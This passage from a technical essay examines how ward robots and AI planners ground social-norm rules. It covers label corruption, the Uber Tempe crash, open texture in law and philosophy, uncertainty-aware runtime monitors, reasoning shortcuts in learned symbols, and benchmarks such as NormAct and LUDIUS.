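| Corruption: other labels replace a step's labels | Not immune | Not immune | Not immune |

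R1 evaluates each step separately, so repeating or reordering steps doesn't change the result. A flickering label is a form of corruption. If corruption can affect any number of steps, it can turn any finite trace into any other of the same length, so only rules that ignore the labels are immune. The designers therefore need an assumption about the detector, such as that it never errs for more than two steps in a row, and an unfamiliar object may break that assumption.

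### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The automated system was driving, with a human operator at the wheel. Uber's test vehicles had driven that route about 50,000 times. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the system computed in the last seconds before the impact.

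The system could classify an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", meaning unknown. It predicted an object's path from a typical goal for the object's class and from the object's tracking history, the places where the system had already detected it. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, the goal was to continue along the lane. Objects classed as "other" had no goal, and the system treated them as standing still. Whenever an object's class changed, the system stopped using the object's tracking history.

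| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
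| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's own lane |

The woman was walking across the road the whole time. Each time the system reclassified her, it lost the evidence of her sideways movement, and whenever it kept a class long enough to make a new prediction, it predicted that she would travel along the road.

Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s², with a build-up of at most 5 m/s³. Within these limits, a car at 44 miles per hour needs about 41 meters to stop, and it covers that distance in roughly two seconds at full speed. Two seconds before impact, the system still predicted that the "bicycle" would stay in the next lane. It detected an emergency at 1.2 seconds, then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it worried about false alarms. The system was not designed to brake hard just to make a collision less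 severe, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car was traveling at 39 miles per hour when the operator took the wheel, 0.02 seconds before impact.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because of her phone, and that Uber's inadequate safety procedures contributed. It also found that the system never classified the woman as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk, and that its design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The system assigned no goal to pedestrians away from crosswalks, although it might have predicted the crossing from her measured speed if it had continuously classified her as a pedestrian. The agency concluded that Uber had not adequately managed what it called the anticipated risk from this limitation. The system's design did not cover the situation, even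 though people cross roads between crosswalks every day.

The crash is relevant here because later steps in Uber's system depended on a fixed set of categories. It is not evidence about how well learned temporal-logic rules work, since the system did not learn any. In 4.4 seconds the system showed both the nearest-category error and the flicker from the ward table, and its "other" class had nearly the same effect as reporting nothing. Deleting the history was a separate design choice, which Uber reversed after the crash. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber told the NTSB the revised software would have identified the woman and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. That is Uber's own estimate for a case it already knew, so it is weak evidence of how the software would handle an unforeseen one.

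### Open texture

A better detector would have helped in Tempe, since anybody looking at the woman would have called her a pedestrian. It is less clear what a perfect detector should report about the daughter on the screen. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann described such cases in 1945. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) explains that a word has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor the facts determine whether the word applies. Waismann asked what we should say about a cat that grew to a gigantic size or came back from the dead, and about a substance that passed every chemical test for gold but emitted a new kind of radiation.

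Open texture differs from vagueness. "Tall" is vague, and a definition such as "at least 1.835 meters" removes most of the doubt. Definitions cannot do the same for open texture, because nobody knows in advance where the doubt will come from. The ward designers dealt with the vagueness of "near" by choosing two meters, but that choice does not settle whether, in the daughter's case, to measure the distance to the screen or to her home.

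Shapiro and Roberts observe that open texture often appears when an assumption behind a word's normal use fails. One example, which they take from Simon Blackburn, is the word "mother". For a long time, the same woman produced the egg, carried the child and (adoption aside) raised it, and the word's use relied on this. Similarly, near_person relies on a person's body, face and voice being in one place, but the visitor robot separates them.

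In a lecture published in 1958, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart raised a similar problem in law with a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. He argued that the rule plainly covers cars, but asked whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and airplanes. Fuller (1958) replied to him in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*. Fuller's best-known counterexample is a military truck that a group wants to set up in the park as a war memorial. He thought the rule did not forbid the truck, even though it is a vehicle, because the rule was not aimed at memorials. According to Jotwell, the usual answer is that a working truck does fall under the rule and that the case merely shows that rules can have unwelcome results.

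Course notes from Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law* (2024) add a hypothetical case that closely resembles a trained classifier. In this case, every past decision under the park rule concerned four-wheeled things that people use on land and that can carry a person. A judge who used these features as the test would ban wheelchairs and let helicopters land. The features fit every past decision because no one had yet had to choose between them and the reason for the rule.

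Hart later wrote about the open texture of law. Thornton (2023), in *Closing In on Open Texture*, argues that Waismann was writing about concepts, while Hart's idea is closer to ordinary vagueness in legal rules. Hart and others also held that legal rules can always turn out to have unlisted exceptions. Schauer (2011), in *On the Open Texture of Law*, argues that this need not be so. If Schauer is right, a hospital may decide that a rule applies as written even when the result is bad. That might be reasonable for a rule against opening the medicine cabinet, but hardly for R1.

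### An error in the label or a gap in the norm

To find out what went wrong in a new case, the hospital can ask the staff which propositions held in the recording and, separately, what the robot should have done.

Everybody would say that a person was near in the case of the fallen patient, so a detector that reported nothing made an error. If the hospital corrects that error, the robot slows down and drives past the patient, which is still wrong. The staff's norm includes a duty to call for help that R1 lacks, and the five propositions do not distinguish a patient on the floor from a patient in bed.

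In the guide dog case, everybody would say that no person was near, so the label is correct. The staff would still slow down because their norm covers dogs, but the learned formula does not cover them because nobody brought a dog while the learner was collecting recordings.

The daughter's case is harder. Some nurses would say that she was there and others that she was not, and they might also disagree about whether the robot may speak. The gap is in the norm itself, because there was no settled practice to learn, so the hospital has to make a decision. According to Shapiro and Roberts, communities of speakers in this position decide the case one way or the other, let the word have two senses, or coin new terms. The designers could coin two, body_near for collisions and voice_present for conversations. Some open texture would remain, for example if the daughter sent a recorded message.

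The staff's answers about what was true should determine the label, and their answers about conduct should determine the rule. The distinction can seem arbitrary for R1 alone, because counting dogs as persons would lead to the same conduct as changing the rule. But the rule that the robot may speak only when somebody is there to listen also uses near_person, so counting dogs as persons would allow the robot to announce the linen to the dog.

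*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticizes Waismann for not clearly separating questions of meaning from questions of knowledge. The distinction matters in practice because a closer look will help the detector tell whether a shape on the floor is a person or a laundry bag, but no amount of looking will settle whether the daughter is near, which depends on what "near" means.

Programs can help draft a repair. *Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (2026) describes a system in which a learned component proposes changes to a temporal specification and a separate symbolic component decides whether to activate them. This division of labor suits the dog case, but in the daughter case somebody has to choose the norm before a proposal can be checked against it.

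### Old goals in a new model

Updating the vocabulary also raises the question of what the old rules mean in the new one. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) examines this problem for goals in general. In its example, an agent's goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent replaces its classical physics with quantum physics, its new model may not refer to atoms, leaving the goal without a clear meaning.

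De Blanc proposes translating the new model into the old one. The goal is a function U that gives each state of the old model a value. A map φ takes each new state s to a probability distribution over old states, and U(φ(s)) then gives s a value. A program searches for φ and a reverse map that let each model predict the other's action effects and sensor readings as closely as possible.

He tested this on an agent that believes a corridor has four places, wants to stand at the right end, and then discovers that there are five. The best map from ten runs matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one. It sent the new second place to the old second, the new fourth to the old third, and the new middle place to the old second and third with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. The agent therefore keeps its goal and should stand at the new right end.

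The result depends on the goal. If the agent had wanted to stand at the old second place, the new middle place would be worth about half as much as the new second one. This figure comes from the structure of the two corridors, not from what the designers wanted. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc, says it is too slow for large models, and leaves open what to do when the agent's sensors change, as they would if the ward bought a new camera.

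The method also cannot express that the guide dog corresponds to nothing in the old model. The map must distribute every new state over the old ones, with probabilities that add up to one, so the dog might become 60% person and 40% furniture. This is the same nearest-category behavior, except that the dog is split among several categories instead of assigned to one.

### Detectors that can answer "unknown"

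The obvious remedy is to let the detector answer "unknown" as well as true or false, but most monitors cannot handle a third value. Ferrando and Malvone (2024), in *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information*, point out that standard methods treat a proposition absent from the trace as false. One rule for their simulated rover, which inspects barrels of nuclear waste, is that it must not abort its mission unless there is gamma radiation. The radiation is real and the rover rightly turns back, but the radiation label does not reach the monitor, so a standard monitor reports a violation.

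Ferrando and Malvone replace each proposition p with two, "p is true" and "p is false", and a trace may contain neither. If the monitor cannot distinguish a cut in a barrel from a rust stain, it records a value only when both are present or both are absent, and otherwise leaves the entry blank. They prove that whenever their monitor returns "satisfied" or "violated", a monitor with complete information would return the same verdict. The proof assumes that every entry the monitor receives is correct, so it does not cover a detector that reports an empty floor where a patient is lying.

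A formula with unknown parts can still have a definite value. In the three-valued logic of the mathematician Stephen Kleene, as *Synchronous Observers Revisited for Runtime Verification of Lustre Using STL* (2026) describes it, an unknown value spreads only where it could still change the outcome. For R1 this gives:

| near_person | slow | near_person → slow |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | True |
| Yes | No | False |
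| No | Yes or no | True |
| Unknown | Yes | True |
| Unknown | No | Unknown |

The fourth row shows what the robot should do. If it cannot tell whether a person is near, it can slow down, which makes R1 true either way. Similarly, it can keep R2 by staying silent whenever it cannot tell whether there is a conversation.

Kleene's method evaluates each part of a formula separately, which can lose information. For example, under the clumsy rule (near_person → slow) ∧ (¬near_person → slow), if the robot is fast and near_person is unknown, both halves are unknown and so is the whole, even though the robot breaks the rule whether or not somebody is near. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, defines verdicts by what an observer can know. The verdict is "true" if the formula holds in every course of events compatible with the observations, "false" if it holds in none, and inconclusive otherwise.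 This correctly gives "false" here, but it requires a model of which courses of events are possible, and an unforeseen situation is likely to be missing from it.

An observer may never find out whether a hidden event happened. In one of Bollig's examples, a visible signal follows every hidden error, so the observer eventually knows about it. In another, the observer sees the same things whether or not the error occurs, so it can never know. If a patient falls outside the camera's view, the robot can find out only if something visible happens afterwards, such as a nurse running to the room.

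Future events are another source of unknowns. No finite recording can refute "somebody will eventually help the patient", since help may still come. Fischer (2025), in *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems*, notes that three-valued monitors stay inconclusive forever on many such formulas, and replaces their verdicts with predictions that carry a confidence score. The predictions are certain to become correct at some point, but there is no guaranteed deadline, so a correct prediction may come too late to help a patient on the floor.

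An "unknown" label helps only if the system has a good rule for handling it. Uber's software had such a label, a class called "other", but treated the objects in it as standing still. Caution also makes trips longer. On a 400-meter trip at one meter per second, a robot that slows to half that speed over the 20% of the route where it is uncertain takes 20% longer. Staff who find the delay annoying will ask for a detector that outputs "unknown" less often, just as Uber suppressed braking because it was worried about false alarms.

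A cautious action is not always available, either. Slowing down satisfies R1, but if a rule requires the robot to call the staff whenever somebody is lying on the floor, the robot can be sure of following it only by also calling about every laundry bag that might be a person. Two rules can also require opposite precautions, as they did for Waymo's cars at school buses, where one called for staying put and the other for clearing the way. And if the detector gives an uncertain result for the fallen patient, a robot that follows R1 cautiously will slow down but still drive past.

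### Alarms for unfamiliar input

Designers can add a separate program that compares each camera image with the training images and raises an alarm when the difference is too large, rather than rely on the detector's own uncertainty estimates. This program has the same base-rate problem as the detector for interrupting. Unfamiliar things are rare, so even with a low false-alarm rate, most of its alarms can be false.

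The alarm also responds to appearance, which may not match what matters to a norm. A new floor color would trigger it for days. The visitor robot might not trigger it at all, because the camera has already recorded thousands of faces and wheeled objects.

Some monitors come with a statistical guarantee. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) considers monitors that estimate, from camera images alone, the margin by which a formula holds. The goal is to overestimate the true margin with probability at most α. The designers calibrate the monitor on recorded episodes whose true states they know, all drawn from the same system. With α at 5%, the monitor may overestimate the margin in 50 of 1,000 episodes. If a guide dog appears in one episode in 1,000, the monitor could overestimate the margin in every episode with a dog and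 still meet the guarantee. If dogs later become common, the old episodes no longer represent the ward, so the guarantee does not hold.

### Treating unseen features as uncertain in value

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) examines how reward functions handle novelty. In its example, a designer writes a robot's reward function for dirt paths and grass, but the robot encounters lava. Its terrain detector produces a meaningless classification, the reward function turns this into an arbitrary number, and the robot may drive into the lava.

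Their remedy is to treat the designer's reward function as evidence about what she wants, in the environment she had in mind. The reward is a sum of features with weights. The robot assumes that the designer chose her weights w̃ with probability

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β · w*ᵀφ̃),

where w* stands for the weights she really wants, φ̃ for the average features of the paths that w̃ produces in the training environment, and β for how good she is at designing rewards. If the training environment contains no lava, the lava entry in φ̃ is zero for every possible w̃, so her choice reveals nothing about how she values lava. The robot's uncertainty about that weight stays as large as it was at the start.

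The robot then plans for the worst case among the weights that remain plausible. Suppose crossing an unknown patch is equally likely to be worth −10 or +10, and a detour is worth −3. The average value of crossing is 0, so a robot that maximized the average would cross. This robot takes the detour because crossing could be worth −10.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested a robot on maps with 5% lava after training maps that had none. The robot mostly avoided the lava when lava had its own feature, although the designer had given that feature no meaningful weight. It did about as well when the reward depended directly on 50 raw measurements per cell. When a classifier first sorted each cell into dirt, grass or target, all methods did much worse, since the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava cell as the target.

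The classifier condition is the one that resembles a fixed vocabulary, because its labels no longer contain the evidence that the cell is unusual. A norm learner could borrow the idea by keeping every rule that fits its recordings. In recordings from a ward without dogs, R1 and "be slow near people and animals" fit equally well, and a robot that obeyed both would slow for the guide dog. But the five original propositions cannot express the second rule.

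The method also makes the robot avoid good surprises as well as bad ones, a limit the paper illustrates with a giant pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected asking the designer questions to be the key improvement, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) followed. Later work such as *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) still describes a choice between several definitions of caution, including the worst case for each state, the worst case for a whole path, and a comparison with a baseline.

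The choice of baseline affects what the robot does on the ward. In one version from 2017, the robot uses its starting state as the baseline and tends to stay where it is when it is very uncertain. Staying still is sensible when it meets the guide dog. When it meets the fallen patient, staying still is better than driving on, but someone still needs to call a nurse.

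## Learning the propositions or doing without them

The designers fixed the ward's vocabulary of propositions before the robot encountered a guide dog or a patient on the floor. A program could instead learn the propositions from data, or a general-purpose model could steer the robot without propositions, using its own judgment of what is appropriate.

### Training a detector from verdicts on whole sequences

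People usually train a detector by labeling images one at a time. For 100 recordings of 100 steps, labeling the ward's five propositions at every step takes 50,000 decisions, while giving each recording a single verdict of acceptable or not takes 100. If the designers already know the rule, they can train a detector from these verdicts alone. *Time to Reason* (Andreoni, Buliga and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a factory where workers cut, weld, inspect and package, and must not package until the inspection is complete. A neural network receives sequences of images and one verdict per sequence, but no labels for the activity in each image.

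Training requires a way to turn uncertain readings of images into an uncertain verdict. Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2024), in *Neural Reward Machines*, do this with a finite-state machine whose state is a list of probabilities. For the factory rule, the machine needs three states: waiting for inspection, inspected and violated. While it is waiting, "inspecting" moves it to inspected and "packaging" moves it to violated, and it never leaves either of those states. After each image, the program computes

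q⁽ᵗ⁾ = Σᵢ pᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾ · q⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾Mᵢ,

where pᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾ is the probability that image t shows activity i, q⁽ᵗ⁾ lists the probabilities of the machine's states after image t, and the table Mᵢ records where activity i takes the machine from each state.

Suppose a sequence has two images, packaging and then inspecting, so it breaks the rule. The untrained network gives these probabilities:

| | Inspecting | Packaging | Cutting or welding |
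|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Image 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

After the first image, the machine is in the violated state with probability 0.3 and still waiting with probability 0.1. After the second, the probability of a violation is 0.3 + 0.1 · 0.4 = 0.34. The verdict is a violation, so the loss is −ln 0.34, or about 1.08, and training changes the network to reduce it. Moving 0.01 of probability from inspecting to packaging raises the probability of a violation by 0.01 for the first image but by only 0.001 for the second. Training therefore mostly corrects the prediction for the first image, which shows the violation. It also pushes the prediction for the second image slightly in the wrong direction, which only other sequences can correct.

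The update has the same form as Independent Belief Updating, so it would also become overconfident if the robot looked at the same half-hidden patient ten times.

Andreoni and colleagues' own method computes a degree of truth between 0 and 1 for the formula without using the machine, for example by taking the smaller of two values for "and" and the larger for "or". It matched and sometimes beat the best earlier probabilistic method, and it scaled much better to harder problems. The choice of arithmetic for "and" and "or" significantly affected accuracy.

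### Results in simulated worlds

Umili and colleagues tested agents that knew the formula for their task but not what its symbols looked like. The agents moved on a grid inspired by Minecraft, containing a pickaxe, a gem, a door and lava, and received either their coordinates or a 64 × 64 pixel image. Some tasks required visiting items in any order or in a fixed order, and harder ones also prohibited certain items. The agents learned to recognize the items from the rewards while learning to act. They did much better than a neural network with memory and nearly as well as agents given the true labels, especially when they received coordinates.

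The rewards rose as an agent came closer to finishing its task. The network would have learned much less from a single reward at the end, which shows only that the last item was one of those that can complete the task. Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization*, overcame this limitation by training one agent on many formulas at once. The agent received 1 for satisfying a formula, −1 for violating it and 0 otherwise. In a Minecraft-like grid and a continuous navigation world, its performance was close to that of an agent given the true labels, including on formulas it had not seen in training.

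*DeepDFA* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2026) turns the rule into a neural network layer. It outperformed standard sequence models, including transformers, at classifying image sequences and learning to act.

In all of these experiments the designers supplied the rule, but a norm learner has to find it. Dewidar and Umili (2025), in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, train the tables Mᵢ and the reward table together with the network by comparing the machine's predicted rewards with those the agent receives. A temperature setting pushes the probabilities in the tables toward 0 or 1, so the result approaches an ordinary finite-state machine. The designers choose only the numbers of symbols and states.

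On the same kinds of grid tasks, this agent generally earned more reward than agents with a recurrent network, which has memory but no machine. Its lead was largest on tasks with prohibitions, which Dewidar and Umili attribute to the immediate penalty for each violation. Whether the machine had 5 or 30 states made little difference. They gave the learner the true number of symbols, five, and acknowledge that designers would often not know it. The method would also need rewards on the ward, including penalties for misconduct, but recordings of well-behaved staff contain no rewards or penalties.

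All the methods tested in the grid worlds assume that exactly one symbol holds at a time. That assumption fits a grid, where a robot stands on one item or none, but on the ward near_person, in_conversation and slow often hold together. Pannacci and colleagues point out that designers can treat each combination as its own symbol. The ward would then need 32 symbols instead of five, and some would be very rare in the recordings.

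### Learned symbols with the wrong meaning

Dewidar and Umili's symbols have numbers instead of names. Swapping symbols 2 and 4 in both the network's output and the tables changes no prediction, and five symbols can be numbered in 120 ways. To read the learned rule, a person must first look at the images that the network assigns to each symbol and decide what they have in common.

When the designers supply the rule, the symbols have names from the start, but training does not ensure that the names fit. Suppose the robot has to visit the pharmacy and the linen room on every round,

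F pharmacy ∧ F linen_room,

and a network learns to recognize the two rooms from verdicts on whole rounds. A network that swaps the rooms gets every verdict right, because a round that includes both rooms still includes both after the swap. No number of recorded rounds can reveal which picture shows the pharmacy.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) surveys research on reasoning shortcuts, in which a model's predictions are accurate and obey the rule but the concepts behind them are wrong. In its main example, a car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. A network that labels pedestrians as red lights still stops whenever it should. If engineers reuse it in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance drives on when pedestrians are on the road.

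They count the shortcuts in a task by checking every way α of replacing the true concepts g with others:

number of shortcuts = Σ_α 1[β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data] − 1.

Here β gives the verdict that the rule assigns to a combination of concepts. The bracket equals 1 if the replacement changes no verdict, and the −1 excludes the correct assignment from the count. More varied training data can reduce the count by including a combination for which a wrong replacement changes the verdict.

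Umili and colleagues studied shortcuts in temporal rules that no data can remove, because the formula stays equivalent when its symbols are reassigned. In one task, the agent must visit the pickaxe, the lava and the door in any order, and two more symbols stand for the gem and the empty floor. Of the 5⁵ = 3,125 ways to reassign the five symbols, 24 leave every reward unchanged, because the three items to visit can trade names in 6 ways, and the gem and the floor, which do not matter to the task, can each take either of their two names, giving 4 ways. Tasks without prohibitions had 27.3 such assignments on average, including the correct one, while tasks with prohibitions had only 6. Their algorithm took less than a second per task, compared with about seven minutes for checking every assignment, and designers can run it before they collect any data.

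R1 allows a shortcut that is harder to notice, because "if a person is near, the robot is slow" means the same as "if the robot is not slow, nobody is near". A network that learns both propositions from verdicts can therefore output near_person whenever the robot is fast and slow whenever nobody is near. These labels reproduce every verdict, and a robot that obeys R1 with them behaves correctly. But if the hospital reuses the near_person detector for G(robot_speaks → near_person), the robot may speak only while driving fast.

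Taking slow from the wheel sensors removes that shortcut but leaves another. A slow step satisfies R1 whether or not anybody is near, so the verdicts constrain near_person only at steps where the robot is fast. A network could therefore fit the verdicts while outputting false for near_person whenever the robot is slow, and it would miss every patient whom the robot correctly slows down to pass. If the staff never break R1, every verdict is "acceptable", and a detector that always outputs false fits the verdicts perfectly.

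### When verdicts determine the symbols

Marconato and colleagues report proofs of when this happens. If the network can learn any mapping from inputs to concepts, and two combinations of concepts lead to the same verdict, even unlimited data cannot determine the concepts. R1 has this problem at a single step, because near_person and slow form four combinations but there are only two verdicts.

The result is less discouraging if the same network reads each image separately, as in the factory. Suppose a network learns to read handwritten zeros and ones from pairs of digits. If each pair is labeled only with whether the digits differ, the network can fit the labels while reading every zero as a one and every one as a zero. Labeling each pair with its sum prevents this swap, because two zeros make 0 and two ones make 2.

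In temporal rules, order can help identify the symbols, as the sum does. The rule F(pharmacy ∧ F linen_room) requires the pharmacy first and the linen room later, so swapping the two names turns some good rounds into bad ones. If the only other symbol is the corridor, and the recordings include every short sequence of the three places, only the correct naming reproduces all the verdicts. Training on many formulas has a similar effect, because a swap goes undetected only if it preserves the verdicts of every formula. This may partly explain why Pannacci and colleagues' agent did well with such sparse rewards.

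The designers cannot invent norms to make their detectors easier to train, but they can label a few images directly. One picture of the pharmacy with the correct name is enough, in principle, to resolve the swap. For R1, the choice of images matters. The shortcut that reports near_person whenever the robot is fast is correct both when the robot passes a patient quickly and when it moves slowly along an empty corridor, so labeling those images would not expose it. An image of the robot passing a patient slowly would expose both this shortcut and the detector that reports nobody at low speed. Marconato and colleagues regard preventing shortcuts without significant labeling costs as an open problem.

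### Inventing a proposition

When the vocabulary lacks a proposition that a norm depends on, predicate invention, a technique from robot planning, can add it. A predicate is a proposition with a slot for an object, such as asleep(patient). A program looks for situations that have the same description in the vocabulary, such as a routine visit and an emergency at the ward door. It proposes predicates that would distinguish them and keeps the useful ones.

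In *ExoPredicator* (2025), a robot-planning system, a language model proposes concepts based on successful demonstrations, and the system translates them into predicates written in Python. The system keeps the set of predicates that lets its planner find, with little computation, plans similar to the demonstrations. *SkillWrapper* (2025) and *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (2025) belong to the same line of research.

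This way of choosing predicates could find some norms. If the staff drove silently past sleeping patients, a plan that announces the linen there would differ from their demonstrations, and a predicate for sleep would bring the two closer. For a norm that came up only twice in the recordings, the gain in similarity might be too small to justify the extra planning. ExoPredicator also simplifies perception by giving the robot every object feature it needs to evaluate its predicates, so the robot doesn't have to find them in camera images. The code for asleep(patient) can use a feature for closed eyes only if somebody has already supplied one. The system can therefore add predicates, but only ones it can compute from a fixed list of features.

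A person can also easily give an invented predicate the wrong name. Suppose the program invents a predicate that tests whether the corridor lights are dim, to account for nurses sometimes entering without knocking. The predicate picks out the same 12 door encounters as the proposition "night". Because 9 of them are emergencies, a nurse who looks through the recordings might well name the predicate "emergency". To test the name, she needs recordings chosen to contradict it, such as a quiet night visit and a daytime collapse.

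People can help shape the predicates during learning as well as name them afterwards. InterPreT, an earlier robotics project, learns predicates from people's feedback in ordinary language, so a nurse could tell the program that the collapse matters before it learns a predicate based on the lights. Each added predicate still brings the drawbacks of a larger vocabulary.

### The argument for a model without propositions

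General-purpose models that take images and text already have some sense of social norms, so a robot might not need rules at all. The argument for this is that grounding failures come from the fixed vocabulary, and a general-purpose model has no fixed vocabulary, so it has no grounding failures.

The first premise is only partly true, because a fixed vocabulary explains wrong definitions and missing propositions, but misses and false alarms come from perception. The remote agent who answered "No" about the Austin school bus was wrong despite having an ordinary person's understanding of school buses.

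A model without proposition labels cannot have a grounding failure in the strict sense, because such failures require labels. But it can still ignore a relevant fact, such as that somebody is asleep, and a patient cares whether the robot takes such facts into account. The question is how often the model ignores them.

### NormAct

*NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested three multimodal language models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, as planners in 550 simulated everyday scenes, 50 for each of eleven kinds of task. In each scene, the model could reach an ordinary goal either by following a norm or by breaking it, for example by using a crosswalk or not. It received a first-person image, a copy with the objects marked, the goal and a list of possible actions, and returned a sequence of actions. The instruction did not mention the norm, but the image contained the evidence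 for it.

Without guidance, the planners reached the goal in 67.4% of the trials and followed the norm in 24.7%. In 779 of the 1,650 trials, they reached the goal but broke the norm. Zhao and colleagues then repeated the scenes with a hint about the kind of norm, such as "traffic rules", and with the specific rule.

| Guidance | Norm followed | Goal reached and norm followed | Did not infer the norm | Gave up goal or norm for the other |
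|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7% | 20.3% | 47.3% | 6.8% |
| Kind of norm | 43.9% | 34.5% | 32.8% | 18.0% |
| Specific rule | 63.8% | 50.6% | 12.5% | 21.9% |

The last two columns come from an automatic classifier that gave each failure a single cause. The other failures involved misreading the scene or turning a known norm into the wrong actions. Stating the rule reduced failures to infer a norm by almost three quarters, but conflicts between the norm and the goal became more common.

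The gap was very large for some tasks. When the planners should have returned a shared object after use, they achieved the goal in 62.7% of trials without guidance but never returned the object. With the rule, they returned it in half of the trials. They respected private rooms in 0.7% of trials without guidance and in 71.3% with the rule. So the models could often plan the right conduct when given the rule, but rarely applied the norm on their own.

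Zhao and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro three other kinds of text to find out what was missing. The first was a human-written description of the relevant objects, their states and their positions, without the norm or any advice. The second was a set of five general norms retrieved by a search program from a collection of 150,000. The third was a short note about the likely norm, generated from the image and the goal by a small model called NormPredictor.

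| Text given to Gemini 3 Pro | Goal reached | Norm followed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Retrieved general norms | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| Description of the relevant facts | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| Specific rule | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |
| NormPredictor's note | 74.2% | 50.2% | 46.0% |
| NormPredictor's note, written without the image | 31.6% | 36.7% | 15.8% |

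Describing the facts produced almost as much compliance with the norm as stating the rule. Gemini 3 Pro had evidently learned many of these norms, because it could apply them once it had the relevant facts in words. When the same facts were only visible in the image, they rarely affected the plan. This failure corresponds to a missing proposition, although the model has no list of propositions.

The experiment supports this reading but doesn't show why the image was not enough. The model may have failed to recognize an object, or it may have recognized it and not treated it as relevant. The people who wrote the descriptions selected the facts that matter, and that selection hints at the norm. The poor result for retrieved norms is also weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody checked whether the five norms fit the scene, and a perfectly chosen norm would have been nearly the same as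 the specific rule.

The clearest case of bad grounding is the note NormPredictor wrote from the goal alone, without the image. With this note, Gemini 3 Pro did worse on both measures together than with no text at all, although it could still see the scene. A confident guess about which norm applies can therefore do more harm than offering no guess.

NormAct uses synthetic images and short tasks, omits real sensor noise, and assumes one norm per scene. Newer models have also replaced the three it tested, so its percentages are a poor guide to how the best current planners would perform.

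### LUDIUS

*LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with newer models, gives a more favorable result, but for a different ability. It simulates a household robot over six separate weeks, with 750 scored episodes in total. One week follows a family celebrating Seollal, the Korean Lunar New Year, and gives the robot the family's customs in writing. The strongest models passed 87% of that week's episodes, and GPT-4o, the oldest model tested, passed 37%.

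A model might pass because it already knows Korean customs. To rule this out, Kim and colleagues reversed the rules in 11 episodes, for example by requiring the robot to serve children before elders, and ran seven leading models on them. Of the 57 model-episode pairs that had passed under the original rules, 56 also passed under the reversed ones, so the models were following the written rules even when these contradicted custom.

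The figure of 56 out of 57 covers only the combinations that had passed at first. Seven models and 11 episodes make 77 combinations, so the pass rate under the reversed rules is between 73% and 99%. The experiment also tests only part of what a robot has to do, because the models had help working out who was an elder. The software around them drew labeled boxes on the faces it recognized, and the simulator supplied each speaker's identity. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that one family's holiday customs are a narrow sample.

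NormAct mainly tests whether a model detects that an unstated norm applies, and the reversed episodes test whether it follows a stated one. *NormGym* uses hidden, arbitrary norms and allows a direct comparison of the two. Li and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol finished its *NormGym* task without a violation in 44.0% of episodes when it had to work out the norm and in 90.7% when it was given the norm in words. In one run, the model kept a wrong belief about the norm even though 173 moves by others contradicted it, and revised the belief only after it was penalized itself.

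These results support giving written rules to general-purpose models, not dropping rules altogether. "Serve elders first" is an explicit rule, but its words have no fixed detectors, so a robot that follows it has no fixed vocabulary in the sense used here. It can treat a great-aunt as an elder even if nobody listed her. However, staff cannot tell from the rule whom the model will count as an elder, and part of the norm again depends on the detector.

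When no rule is written down, current models still make mistakes that a careful visitor would avoid. In LUDIUS's safety week, models failed some episodes because they did not apply common knowledge, such as the danger of electrical appliances in water. The best model passed 86% of that week's episodes.

### Finding and repairing a fault

If a robot passes a patient in a wheelchair at full speed and a nurse reports it, the hospital's options depend on how the robot represents the norm.

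| The robot uses | What the staff can look up | Repair | Test of the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designers' propositions and R1 | near_person was false at that step | Retrain the person detector with wheelchair users | Run old recordings through the new detector and compare the labels |
| Learned symbols and a learned machine | Symbol 3 was absent, and the images that the network does assign to symbol 3 | Label some images and retrain | As above, after checking that the other symbols still mean the same |
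| A general model with written rules | The rule, the images and the action | Reword the rule or replace the model | Stage encounters, with wheelchairs and without |
| A general model without rules | The images and the action | Add an instruction or replace the model | Stage encounters of every kind that matters |

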